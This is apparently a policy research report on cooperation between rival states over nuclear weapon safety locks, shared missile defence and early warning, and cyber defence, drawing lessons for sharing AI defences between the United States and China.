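Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and promoted the exchanges he describes, so he is well informed but hardly neutral. In 1994 he and his colleagues told the Department of Energy that China had built its arsenal for reliability and depended on strict procedures for safety. Its warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", a design property that prevents a significant nuclear yield if an accident sets off the explosive at a single point. Chinese weapons scientists told Hecker they were particularly interested in working on safety features built into the weapon.

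Hecker wanted to begin with basic science, as Los Alamos had done with Russia, and move on to weapon safety once the Americans and Chinese knew each other. The State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials. Officials from six agencies supervised it, and by Hecker's account most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's links to the Pakistani and North Korean weapons programmes. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998 the two countries demonstrated a system for guarding and accounting for nuclear material at a civilian institute in Beijing, but by then the Americans had lost much of their contact with the Chinese weapons designers.

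A House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox then effectively ended the programme. The committee began by investigating American companies whose satellites China launched, then widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. An informant had shown in 1995 that China held detailed information about an American submarine warhead, the W88. The Cox report, completed in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. The committee also alleged that China was using the laboratory exchanges to gather intelligence, according to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023).

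Later reviews supported parts of the Cox report. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that Chinese spies had obtained classified information, which had probably helped China develop weapons faster. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It recommended a separate assessment of the laboratory contacts because they might be valuable for safety. Scholars at Stanford University found factual errors in the Cox report and called several of its conclusions unwarranted.

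China formally broke off contact, while Congress and American agencies discouraged any renewal. In late 2003 Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, wrote to offer a fresh start. General Qian Shaojun, then in charge of Chinese weapons research, wanted the letter to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Brooks could get his government to agree only that it had been legal, and Qian insisted on both. The Cox report had also humiliated China's weapons scientists at home, where much of the public believed they had stolen their designs.

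Cooperation on civilian sites recovered. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. In 2016 they opened a training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. Hecker believes that some of these better practices also reached the Chinese weapons complex through China's own civilian institutes, although the Americans could no longer check.

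China's weapons improved despite the American refusal. Chinese and Russian weapons institutes began working together in the early 1990s, and by 1994 Hecker's team suspected that Russia had already helped with the locks. In July 1996 China tested a nuclear device that it said used explosives less prone to accidental detonation. The United States also lost one of its few sources of information about the Chinese programme.

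#### Pakistan and Russia

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the attacks of September 2001 made Washington much more anxious about who might get hold of them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was a more serious obstacle to sharing safety technology in this case, since it still counts Pakistan as a non-nuclear state. Pakistan also worried that an American lock on its weapons might contain a hidden off-switch that would let Washington disable them in a crisis. Only letting Pakistani engineers study the lock down to its last component could have settled that worry, but it would have revealed the design the Americans wanted to protect.

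Russia had the same reasons for suspicion, but its weapons scientists had been meeting their American counterparts since 1992 and had done physics experiments with them. The 1994 Warhead Safety and Security Exchange agreement allowed them to discuss how to protect warheads from accidents and misuse. Ding describes one of their methods, "negative guidance". Americans who could not reveal how they had solved a problem in a US warhead could still tell the Russians that an approach would not work. This advice was useful only if the Russians trusted the Americans, because checking it meant repeating the failed work.

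### Complexity, or cost and benefit

Most earlier explanations start from the giver's interests. In these accounts, a government shares safety technology if the danger it removes outweighs the political damage and the risk of spreading weapons or secrets.

Hostility alone cannot explain the American record. The Soviet Union in 1962 was a far more dangerous enemy than China in the 1990s, yet it got the information and China did not. An explanation based on risks and benefits can easily account for the technology's complexity, because a simple lock reveals little and so carries little risk to share. The benefit was also unusually large in Russia after the Soviet collapse, when the United States feared that weapons and nuclear material might be stolen or sold and was paying to secure them.

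Hecker's account of China partly supports both explanations. Like Ding, he thinks that cooperation on weapon safety had to wait until joint research had built trust. But officials in Washington, worried about espionage, kept the scientists from doing that research. Trust may have been necessary for a complex transfer, but the two governments largely decided whether scientists could build it.

Agnew's 1982 visit falls outside the period that Ding examined in China, and it complicates his argument. Hecker does not record whether the Chinese asked for a basic lock or a more advanced one. If they wanted a basic lock, the United States refused to share a simple technology that it had publicly described twenty years earlier. The refusal fits Ding's theory if they had already read about the basic version and wanted something better.

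Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, offer a more formal version of the giver's choice. The United States can condemn a new nuclear state and hope that it disarms, attack it before its weapons are ready, or accept the weapons and help make them safe. Three factors determine the best option:

- whether American leaders are "purists", who resist any spread of nuclear weapons, or "pragmatists";
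- the other state's size, friendliness and willingness to take risks;
- how far it has got, from having no finished weapon to having a fully deployed arsenal.

Feaver and Niou treat a small enemy such as North Korea as a special case, in which neither side is sure what type of opponent it faces and each acts partly to influence what the other believes. North Korea wants an outcome in which even an aggressive United States never attacks, while the United States wants one in which even a determined North Korea never deploys its weapons. Feaver and Niou also point out that the non-proliferation regime, by denying states access to critical materials, makes it more likely that those which defy it will build unsafe arsenals.

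China in the 1990s was a large country that had possessed nuclear weapons for about thirty years. The United States could not sensibly attack it, and condemnation would not have made it disarm. These factors favored assistance, at least for a pragmatic government, but the United States withheld it. Purism does not convincingly explain this, since the same government was helping Russia with a much larger arsenal. Russia's greater friendliness may explain some of the difference. The model also assumes that the United States can provide assistance simply by deciding to. In China and Pakistan, assistance also required a willing recipient and engineers on both sides who could work together.

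### A permissive action link for AI

In 2020 and 2021 commentators began to call for a "permissive action link for AI", a safeguard that the United States could share with its rivals. The phrase suggests something like the lock of 1962, a separate device that a stranger could copy from a description. Some AI defences are like that, such as patches for shared software and published methods for rewriting old code in a safer form, and governments can share them even when relations are very bad.

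Protecting a particular power grid or hospital network is more like fitting a Category F lock. The adviser needs to know which machines control which others, which can be switched off for repairs and which must keep running. A rival would be reluctant to disclose this information because it would also help an attacker. Something like negative guidance might still be possible. For example, American engineers could warn Chinese colleagues that a certain kind of automated repair had shut down pumps in a trial, without describing the plant where it happened.

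Pakistan's worry about a hidden off-switch applies even more to AI. Under supervised use, the supplier could openly cut off access. A rival that received the model itself could not easily rule out hidden behaviour that its engineers had missed. Source code that both sides can read, such as a Linux patch, largely avoids this problem.

The comparison does not hold for the transfer of a frontier model. Such a model is as complex as anything in a warhead, but anyone who obtains its parameters can copy and run it without understanding how it was trained. The need for tacit knowledge therefore does much less to slow the spread of a model than that of a complex lock. Unlike a lock, a model can also be used to attack.

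A rival may also want tacit knowledge. Hecker came to believe that Chinese visitors to the American laboratories were more interested in how the Americans organised research than in particular weapons. China later rebuilt its own weapons institute along similar lines. Hecker still thinks the exchanges were worthwhile, partly because the Americans learned so much about China. A government that thinks its lead in AI depends on how its laboratories work might judge such exchanges differently.

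Ding's four cases show that enemies can share safety technology, since one example is enough to prove it, but they are much weaker evidence about when sharing will happen. Only one case involves a simple technology, and the United States shared a complex technology in only one. The recipient of that complex technology was Russia after the Soviet collapse, which was poor and unusually open to American visitors, unlike China today. The potential donor in every case was the US government, which owned the technology, whereas private companies own the leading AI models.

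The Russian case may be the closer parallel to AI in one respect. Hecker remembers the Russians as peers, while the Chinese, with 45 nuclear tests to America's 1,054, clearly had more to learn. Chinese AI developers are only months behind the American leaders, so an exchange on AI defences could give both sides useful knowledge. An exchange of that kind would be easier to justify in Washington than one-way sharing.

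### Contact in 2026

The earlier programmes left the two countries with a way to cooperate without involving sensitive technology. Between 2014 and 2020, Stanford researchers and Chinese nuclear experts, many of them from the weapons institute, studied terrorist threats together. Brandt and Hecker explain that the two groups discussed only how to define threats and what a security system should be required to do, assuming that China could by then build whatever equipment it needed. They also ran exercises on an imagined attack with radioactive material. American and Chinese specialists could examine an attack on a hospital network in the same way, without either side having to reveal its tools.

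The pandemic interrupted that work in 2020, and official contact has since dwindled. Hecker describes the two countries' military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters as "essentially nonexistent" in 2026. He also sees similarities between the Cox report and a recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, which accuses the Department of Energy of letting China exploit American research. Simon Thorpe, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, says that official communication channels are down.

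Unofficial talks continue. On 28 and 29 July 2026, experts from both countries met at the training centre outside Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier. The American organiser, NTI (2026), reports that they discussed using AI to manage data and detect intruders at nuclear sites, and identified opportunities for the two governments to cooperate. In Ding's terms, contact of this kind can build trust, but the participants came from research centres and technical institutes and could not commit either government to anything.

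## Attempts to share missile defence and early warning

Sharing missile defences or early-warning systems affects the nuclear balance much more directly than sharing permissive action links, the locks that restrain their owner's weapons. Missile defences work against the enemy's weapons, and governments use early-warning satellites and radars to detect whether they are under attack. Washington and Moscow still discussed sharing both kinds of system repeatedly from 1986 onwards, and for 27 days around New Year 2000 their officers watched for missile launches in the same room.

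### Reagan's offer

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to research ways to shoot down ballistic missiles, including from space. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first and then use missile defences against the few Soviet missiles that survived. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had restricted both countries to very limited missile defences.

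Reagan hoped to calm the Soviets by promising to share the missile shield with them. The National Security Archive's *National Security Planning Group Meeting* (1986) records the plan he gave his advisers that June. Each side would keep researching and invite the other to watch its tests. Neither would deploy a shield until they had agreed to cut their ballistic missiles, and deployment would then keep pace with the cuts. Once tests showed that a system worked, its owner would share it. Treasury Secretary James Baker asked whether the United States would agree to share before it gave up its missiles. The order mattered because a Soviet shield would weaken the American threat of retaliation as long as that threat rested on missiles.

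Reagan made the offer to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik on 11 October 1986. According to the American record, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he proposed a treaty that would commit the United States to share the benefits of the shield as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. Gorbachev said he could not take this seriously, because the Americans would not give his country oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even "milk factories". He said that sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought others would not receive the benefits, but Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what it contained.

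The summit collapsed the next day over a different issue, Gorbachev's demand that SDI work stay inside laboratories for ten years. The two men had come close to agreeing to abolish all nuclear weapons. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1986), a declassified record of the last session, shows that Reagan refused the restriction and repeated his offer to make the shield available. Gorbachev said that people at home would call him a dummy if he cut his missiles while the Americans tested a space defence outdoors. A promise to share the shield in ten years did not protect him from what the United States might do before then.

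### Doubts in Washington

Reagan's officials disagreed about what he had offered. In his June guidance, Reagan had spoken of sharing the system itself. In February 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz told colleagues to stress that the United States was offering the benefits of SDI, "not the technology", and that a world without ballistic missiles was a clear way to share those benefits. Under that interpretation, Moscow might never receive any equipment. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* also quote Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger as saying that the idea of sharing "has always scared the pants off some".

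At the same meeting Reagan suggested an international defence against any ballistic missile, with an international group to monitor the work. Paul Nitze, his arms control adviser, expected the Soviets to pack the group with people they could influence. Reagan answered "Hell no!" when Weinberger asked whether the United States would wait for Soviet agreement.

According to Nitze's *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* (1986), the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned at a meeting two weeks after Reykjavik that giving up all ballistic missiles within ten years could leave the United States at a distinct disadvantage. The country would need more bombers, tankers, air defences and conventional weapons, and the Chiefs could not yet say what these would cost. At the same meeting, Reagan said that Gorbachev had told him "if I had it I wouldn't share".

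By the Washington summit of December 1987, the American offer had become more modest and more practical. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1987) describes proposals to exchange data on each side's programme, open laboratories such as Livermore to visitors, and observe tests together. A Soviet spacecraft could fly close enough to an American sensor experiment to confirm that it was not a weapon. The United States had assumed that the Soviet Union wanted a missile shield, but Gorbachev wanted neither side to have one. He declined because he saw the offer as an invitation to join "a kind of SDI program". He said that such a programme could wear out the Soviet economy and that his country could respond more cheaply in other ways.

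### A global system, on paper

After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia briefly became the more enthusiastic party. In January 1992 President Boris Yeltsin called for a global defence system that Russia and the United States would create and operate jointly. Spring (1992) reported the proposal in *Recognizing the Obvious, Bush Should Declare The ABM Treaty Dead*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that wanted to end the ABM Treaty. In June Yeltsin and President George H. W. Bush agreed to develop a concept for a Global Protection System against limited missile attacks.

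The *Joint United States-Russian Statement on a Global Protection System* (1992), held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, gave a high-level group three things to explore: a centre for sharing early warning, cooperation on missile-defence technology, and a legal basis for both, which might mean changing existing treaties. The ABM Treaty was the obvious one to change, since a global shield would go far beyond what it allowed. The statement did not commit either government to build or pay for anything.

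Leonard and Routh, in *Military Affairs*, list two further joint statements, from July and September 1992. Bush lost the election that November, and the two countries never built the system. By May 1995 Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton were negotiating a narrower and more adversarial question, which was how to separate the missile defences that the ABM Treaty restricted from those meant for shorter-range missiles. Their *Russia-United States Joint Statement on Missile Systems* (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1995) sets out principles for doing so. The two countries revived only the first of the three ideas of 1992, the warning centre.

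### Twenty-seven days in Colorado

The idea of sharing early warning came back because many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so on 1 January 2000 a computer might behave as if it were 1900. The American military was fairly confident of its own warning system but less so of Russia's. If Russian screens went blank or showed a false attack, someone had to be able to tell Moscow quickly that no missiles were coming.

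Time reported that the Russians were unenthusiastic about the American plan for a joint centre, especially after NATO's war over Kosovo, and that the American warning command intended to build it anyway. The two defence ministers signed an agreement on 13 September 1999. Kozaryn (1999) reports in *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data* that under the agreement the United States would pass on missile warnings and other real-time information about events that might cause alarm, such as airspace violations.

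The Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability ran from 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000 at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado, near but outside the main American surveillance centre. Eighteen Russian officers served there, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance*. According to the Los Angeles Times (2000), each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators, and received data from the American command under Cheyenne Mountain. If the crew saw signs of a launch anywhere in the world, they were to consult each other and report to Moscow on a dedicated telephone line.

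The arrangement required little of Russia. The Americans provided the building, the data and the translators, and the centre could operate without Russian warning data. Neither side handed over a sensor or gained a say over the other's forces. The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* calls the centre "fruitful cooperation" at a time when the two governments were quarrelling over Russia's war in Chechnya.

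The centre did its work and closed on time, but the emergency it was built for never happened. If it had, a Russian commander whose own screens had failed would have had to believe an all-clear based on American sensors. The Russian officers in Colorado might have made the all-clear more believable, since they could watch the data arrive, but the Americans still chose what to show them.

### The centre that never opened

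Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to exchange warning data permanently. On 4 June 2000 Clinton and Russia's new president, Vladimir Putin, signed an agreement to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. The agreement, reproduced in the White House's *The President's Trip to Europe* (2000), cites the need to limit the consequences of a false warning of attack. Both countries would supply information from their sensors almost continuously. The centre would also store the advance launch notices that they planned to start exchanging.

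Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) reported that the centre would cost $7 million, occupy a renovated schoolhouse and be ready by June 2001. It would be modelled on the Colorado centre. Cole's short news item *Strategic Weapons* (2000) adds that neither side would reveal which sensor its data came from, and that each might degrade some data to protect its secrets.

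The project then stalled because Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on the equipment it brought into the country and to accept liability for the construction work. Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, hoped that the centre could still open for testing at the end of 2002, according to an older report on the Fox News website (2015). In June 2008 American lawyers were in Moscow, still discussing liability, but the centre never opened. A leaked cable, the State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), confirms that taxes and liability had held up the project since 2000.

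The two governments argued for eight years about the tax on part of a $7 million project. Either could have ended the dispute cheaply by giving way, so its length suggests that neither considered the centre urgent. Liability may still have been a real concern, since Washington may have feared that a concession in Moscow would set a precedent for larger projects in Russia.

### NATO and Russia after 2010

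Russia and the West had practised some cooperation on shorter-range missiles. NATO and Russia held a command-post exercise at a Russian defence ministry institute in Moscow in October 2006, according to a National Academies chronology. A more ambitious attempt began at Lisbon in November 2010, when NATO decided to defend the whole population and territory of its European members against ballistic missiles. The United States would contribute its own European system, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Russian reactions to NATO missile defence* (2012). NATO and Russia agreed to assess the threat together, resume the work on shorter-range defences and study a framework for further cooperation.

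President Dmitry Medvedev proposed a "sectoral" shield, in which Russia would take responsibility for stopping missiles that approached Europe through its sector. NATO refused because its members would have depended on Russia for protection. "We can't do that with any other partner no matter how trusted," said NATO official James Appathurai, quoted by The Moscow Times (2011). NATO instead offered to share data and coordinate responses, and the United States offered Russia a close look at the shield's technical capabilities.

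Russia wanted a legal guarantee that NATO's missile shield would not be used against it. AFP's *Russia says NATO not listening on missile shield* (2011) reports that NATO's secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, dismissed the demand and urged Russia to forget "ghosts of the past". NATO officials later said that their members' parliaments would never agree to such a guarantee, according to The Moscow Times (2012). A meaningful guarantee would have had to limit the shield's size or reach, and Republicans in the United States opposed such limits.

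The Carnegie Endowment (2012) noted that the talks had produced no serious breakthrough by June 2012. NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia in April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, ending talks that had already been stalled for years.

### Why only one of them worked

| Scheme | What Moscow would have received | What had to be settled first | Planned duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDI offer, 1986 | A shield, or only its benefits | A new treaty and the end of ballistic missiles | Permanent |
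| Global Protection System, 1992 | Warnings and technology | New or amended treaties | Permanent |
| Year 2000 centre | American warning data | A short agreement between defence ministries | 27 days |
| Joint Data Exchange Center, 2000 | American data in exchange for its own | Taxes and liability | Permanent |
| NATO-Russia talks, 2010 | Shared data, but no control | Who defends whom, and legal guarantees | Permanent |

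Distrust alone does not explain the difference. It was severe in 1999, when the Colorado centre succeeded, and much milder in 1992, when the Global Protection System failed. Distrust did more damage when a scheme depended on a promise about the future. Gorbachev would have had to trust a later American president to hand over the most advanced military technology in the world. The Russian officers in Colorado, by contrast, could see within hours whether the Americans were keeping their word.

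Fear of revealing secrets affected how each scheme was designed more than whether it succeeded. Officials could limit what they disclosed by placing a centre away from their main command post or by degrading the data. In the NATO talks, the Americans were willing to show Russia more of the missile defence system, but Russia wanted limits on it, which further briefings could not provide.

The security dilemma explains more of these outcomes, but not the failure of the Joint Data Exchange Center. Schemes that involved a shield led to arguments about who could build what, while an assurance that no attack is under way threatens nobody. The Joint Data Exchange Center also dealt only in warnings, between the same two militaries and for much the same purpose. It differed from the Colorado centre mainly in that it had no deadline, was sited on Russian soil (where American equipment was subject to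 Russian tax), and required both sides to supply data.

The deadline may have mattered most. An agreement signed in February 2000 would have been useless for the New Year, so neither government could gain by holding out for better terms. Each month of delay to the Moscow centre did almost no visible harm. But one success is not enough to tell which of these differences was decisive, and a permanent centre on an American base might also have worked.

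### How far the lesson extends to AI

Software patches avoid the problem that made the larger schemes fail, because repairing a hospital network does not stop anyone from retaliating. Russia's objections to a NATO shield are therefore little evidence of whether Washington and Beijing could cooperate on repairs. They are more relevant to AI defences for military networks. A state that could protect its own command systems and still disrupt its rival's would raise something like Gorbachev's fear.

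Reagan's offer most closely resembles a promise of future access to a frontier model. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so a Chinese official could answer such a promise much as Gorbachev did, by listing what the Americans already refuse to sell. An American government would have one advantage over Reagan, who offered a system that did not exist. AI tools that find software flaws already exist, so the offer could begin with a small transfer that the recipient could check at once.

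The Colorado centre is encouraging evidence that military officers from rival states can work side by side on early warning during a serious political dispute. The Moscow centre is a reason not to treat a signed agreement as proof of a working channel, since staff, premises and a budget are better evidence. The same caution applies to the AI incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026.

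Some AI work could have a deadline, as the Year 2000 problem did. When a developer releases a patch for a serious flaw in software that both countries use, American and Chinese response teams could watch for attacks together until most users have installed it. Most dangers from AI have no such deadline, however, and an attacker who knew when the joint watch would end could wait until then to strike.

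Liability would probably be harder to settle than it was in Moscow, where the dispute concerned a schoolhouse. If an American model proposed a repair that shut down a Chinese power station, the losses could be far larger, and the two countries would also have to decide whether the developer, the operator or a government should pay.

China took part in none of these schemes. The United States and Russia operated joint early warning for only 27 days, despite decades of experience negotiating over nuclear weapons, including through a standing commission for complaints under the ABM Treaty.

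## How rival states have cooperated on cyber defence

Between 2013 and 2021 the United States reached understandings on cyber security with both Russia and China, and all three accepted a common set of UN norms. The governments did much less than they had promised.

| Commitment | What governments agreed | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| US and Russia, 2013 | Exchange of technical data, two emergency lines | A few meetings and one reported warning, in 2016 |
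| US and China, 2015 | No hacking for commercial gain, help with investigations, a hotline | Three rounds of talks, an exercise, a working hotline |
| UN norms, 2015 | Spare critical infrastructure, answer requests for help, encourage reporting of flaws | Voluntary, with no inspection |
| US and Russia, 2021 | Expert talks on ransomware and protected sectors | Russian arrests in January 2022 |
| UN contact directory, 2024 | Named officials to call about an incident | Test messages and an exercise |

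### What response teams exchange

Most technical cooperation runs through national computer emergency response teams, or CERTs. Some call themselves CSIRTs, but teams with either name do much the same work, according to *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The teams mainly send each other indicators, which are traces an attacker leaves behind, such as a server's address or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file.

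Suppose infected computers at a Moscow bank keep contacting a server in Ohio. The Russian team sends its American counterpart the server's address, the times of contact and a copy of the malicious program. The American team asks the hosting company to disconnect the server, then searches American networks for the same program. Teams often add a colour label from the Traffic Light Protocol to show how widely the recipient may share the information.

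This kind of exchange requires little trust, because the recipient can check an indicator against its own records and neither side hands over a defensive tool. But sending an indicator reveals that the sender has noticed the attack. If the attackers work for the recipient's government, they can move to another server before anyone traces them further. Rivals can therefore exchange indicators about criminals much more comfortably than about spies.

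### The 2013 channels between Washington and Moscow

Presidents Obama and Putin announced three channels in June 2013, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) describes. The American and Russian response teams would continuously exchange data on malicious programs that appeared to come from each other's territory. Either government could formally inquire about an incident through the nuclear risk reduction centres, which had linked the State Department and the Russian (originally Soviet) Defence Ministry since 1987. In a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator could speak to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council on a secure telephone line.

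Two of the three channels used existing equipment and staff, so the plan avoided the quarrels over tax and liability that stopped the joint warning centre in Moscow. According to the White House, a working group met to discuss how to carry out the measures and agreed to meet regularly. Russia then annexed Crimea in early 2014, and Washington suspended the presidential commission that the group belonged to.

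The best-known use of the channels came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election. NBC News and The Washington Post reported that the Obama administration sent a message through the nuclear centres warning Moscow not to interfere with the vote. The link worked, but the administration used it to make a threat rather than to help with defence.

The amount of data the response teams exchanged is not public. According to TASS, Nikolai Murashov, deputy director of the Russian centre that coordinates responses to computer incidents, complained in July 2021 that many foreign contact points neither asked Russia for help nor answered its requests. Murashov was arguing Russia's side, but unanswered contact points are a common problem in the cases below.

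### The Obama-Xi agreement

In the weeks before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2015, press leaks suggested that the United States was considering sanctions on Chinese people and companies that profited from hacking. On 25 September, Xi and President Barack Obama announced an agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015* judged that the threat of sanctions seemed to have worked.

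The agreement's central promise was that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". It did not cover spying for military or political purposes. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), the two countries also agreed to respond promptly to requests for help with malicious cyber activity and to investigate attacks from their own territory. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how well each side had responded, and a hotline would handle problems with requests.

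#### What the two governments did

The first meeting took place on 1 December 2015. In April 2016, officials talked through an imagined incident in a tabletop exercise. At their second meeting, in June 2016, ministers decided to share threat information regularly, including samples of malicious software, according to the *Joint Summary of Outcomes* (2016). Network protection specialists met in China that August.

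By the third meeting, in December 2016, the hotline was running and the two sides were using a joint status report to follow criminal cases. But according to the Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016), they were still only proposing to exchange malware samples and malicious internet addresses, six months after deciding to do it, and had yet to write the procedures. They also intended to give each other "timely assistance" with incidents affecting critical infrastructure and to keep discussing how to protect it.

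The day after that meeting, the American national security adviser, Susan Rice, told the leader of the Chinese delegation that it was important to adhere fully to the 2015 commitments (Price, 2016, *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price*). The Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cyber security, which was first held in October 2017 and did not last. Chan describes the two countries' past cooperation on cybercrime as limited.

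#### What happened to the intrusions

The agreement is unusual because an outside company measured what happened to the behaviour it was meant to change. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, tracked 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted 262 successful network intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States.

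Active intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*. Lawfare read FireEye's chart as showing fewer than ten a month from the autumn of 2015. Nearly half of the fall therefore came before July 2015, and most of the rest came in the few months around Xi's visit, when the threat of sanctions was also at its height.

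FireEye concluded that the agreement was only one of several causes. The decline began in mid-2014, soon after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking. Xi was also bringing the military's cyber units under tighter control and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends, so he had reasons apart from the agreement to stop any officers who were stealing secrets on the side.

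The figures are also limited because FireEye could see only its customers' networks and the incidents it investigated, so it could not reliably tell whether hackers had stopped or become better at hiding. Even after the agreement, it found 13 groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Some targeted navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses, so an outsider could not easily tell whether they had broken the pledge. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement.

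The drop in intrusions is evidence that pressure and a clear promise may restrain a rival for a while. It is much weaker evidence that rivals can share defences, because restraint required only an order from Beijing to its own hackers, while sharing malware samples required two bureaucracies to agree on procedures and keep sending useful material.

### What the UN norms require

In July 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015) described them as voluntary and non-binding. Three bear directly on shared defence:

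- *Attacks on critical infrastructure.* A state should not conduct or knowingly support activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its use in serving the public, if this is contrary to the state's obligations under international law.
- *Requests for help.* A state should respond to "appropriate requests for assistance" from another whose critical infrastructure is under attack. It should also respond to appropriate requests to curb attacks on such infrastructure coming from its own territory, with due regard for sovereignty.
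- *Vulnerabilities.* States should encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share information on the available remedies.

A further norm protects the response teams themselves. States should not attack one another's teams, and should not use their own to attack anyone.

The qualifications leave governments considerable discretion. A government can enter a power company's network, learn how to shut it down and wait, without damaging anything. It can decide that a request for help is not appropriate. It may share a patch while keeping quiet about flaws that have none, and the norm on vulnerabilities does not specify whether the software's maker or an intelligence agency should hear of a flaw first.

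### A directory of people to call

The experts also recommended a directory of officials whom other states could contact about a serious incident. The directory took nine years to set up. In *Confidence-building measures*, Dominioni (2026) traces the negotiations in a UN working group that began in 2021. States agreed in principle in 2022 and began nominating contacts in January 2024. When the directory opened on 9 May 2024, 92 of the UN's 193 members had joined.

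Each state can list a diplomatic and a technical contact in the UN directory. Russia named its Foreign Ministry and its national response team, and its UN mission warned that the directory must not remain "on paper". In June 2024 the UN emailed every contact, asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. A simulation exercise followed in March 2025.

Negotiators agreed on the directory partly because it requires little of states. Dominioni finds that states resisted intrusive requirements, such as disclosing their cyber capabilities or using a compulsory form for messages. China, the Netherlands, Singapore and others wanted to make vulnerability reporting a separate confidence-building measure. That would have brought the UN much closer to a shared defensive arrangement, but the proposal was dropped from the final texts. States instead adopted eight milder measures, including exchanges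 of good practice on protecting critical infrastructure.

Meyer (2026) recounts in *Global Cyber Security* that on 11 July 2025, after four years of work, the group agreed by consensus to create the UN's first permanent body on cyber security between states. This body, the Global Mechanism, first met in March 2026 and held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July. At that session, Argentina argued that the directory's success would depend on states trusting it enough to use it in an emergency, and not just for test messages, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Côte d'Ivoire was still urging all states to take part in the directory.

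The best example of practical help is Tonga's. After a cyberattack on its health system in 2025, partners it already worked with helped quickly, and Tonga later joined Australia and New Zealand in publicly naming the culprit. These countries are friendly and their specialists already knew one another, so the case supports the value of preparation but provides little evidence about cooperation between rivals.

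Old disputes have also continued in the new body. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* describes a disagreement over who should lead its two working groups, which are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. Most Western states were content to let the chair choose, while Russia, China and Iran wanted every member to approve the choice. Several Western governments suggested starting with ransomware and critical infrastructure. Russia gave more priority to a binding treaty and UN cyber exercises for developing countries, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association that took part.

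### Sixteen sectors and a ransomware gang

The most concrete cooperation between Washington and Moscow came from a crisis over ransomware. In May 2021 criminals believed to be in Russia used it against Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American east coast, and the company shut the line for several days. Weeks later another gang, REvil, attacked the meat company JBS.

President Biden met Putin in Geneva on 16 June and gave him a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that he said should be off limits to attack. The list matched the 16 sectors that American policy already classed as critical, including energy, water, health care, food and finance. Putin did not publicly accept the list, but the two presidents agreed that experts would discuss what should be off limits and follow up on particular criminal cases.

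In July REvil attacked again, through software made by the American company Kaseya, and affected up to 1,500 businesses. Biden called Putin and asked him to act. On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had acted on information from the United States and raided 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected members of REvil. It seized 426 million roubles, foreign currency and 20 expensive cars. An American official said that one of those arrested was responsible for the attack on Colonial Pipeline.

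The United States had given Russia names, and Russia had made arrests. This was exactly what states are expected to do under the norm on attacks from their own territory. But Russian troops were then massing on Ukraine's border, and Moscow may have wanted to show the West what cooperation it would lose. Russia could have been both following the norm and sending that message, and the arrests would have helped American companies either way.

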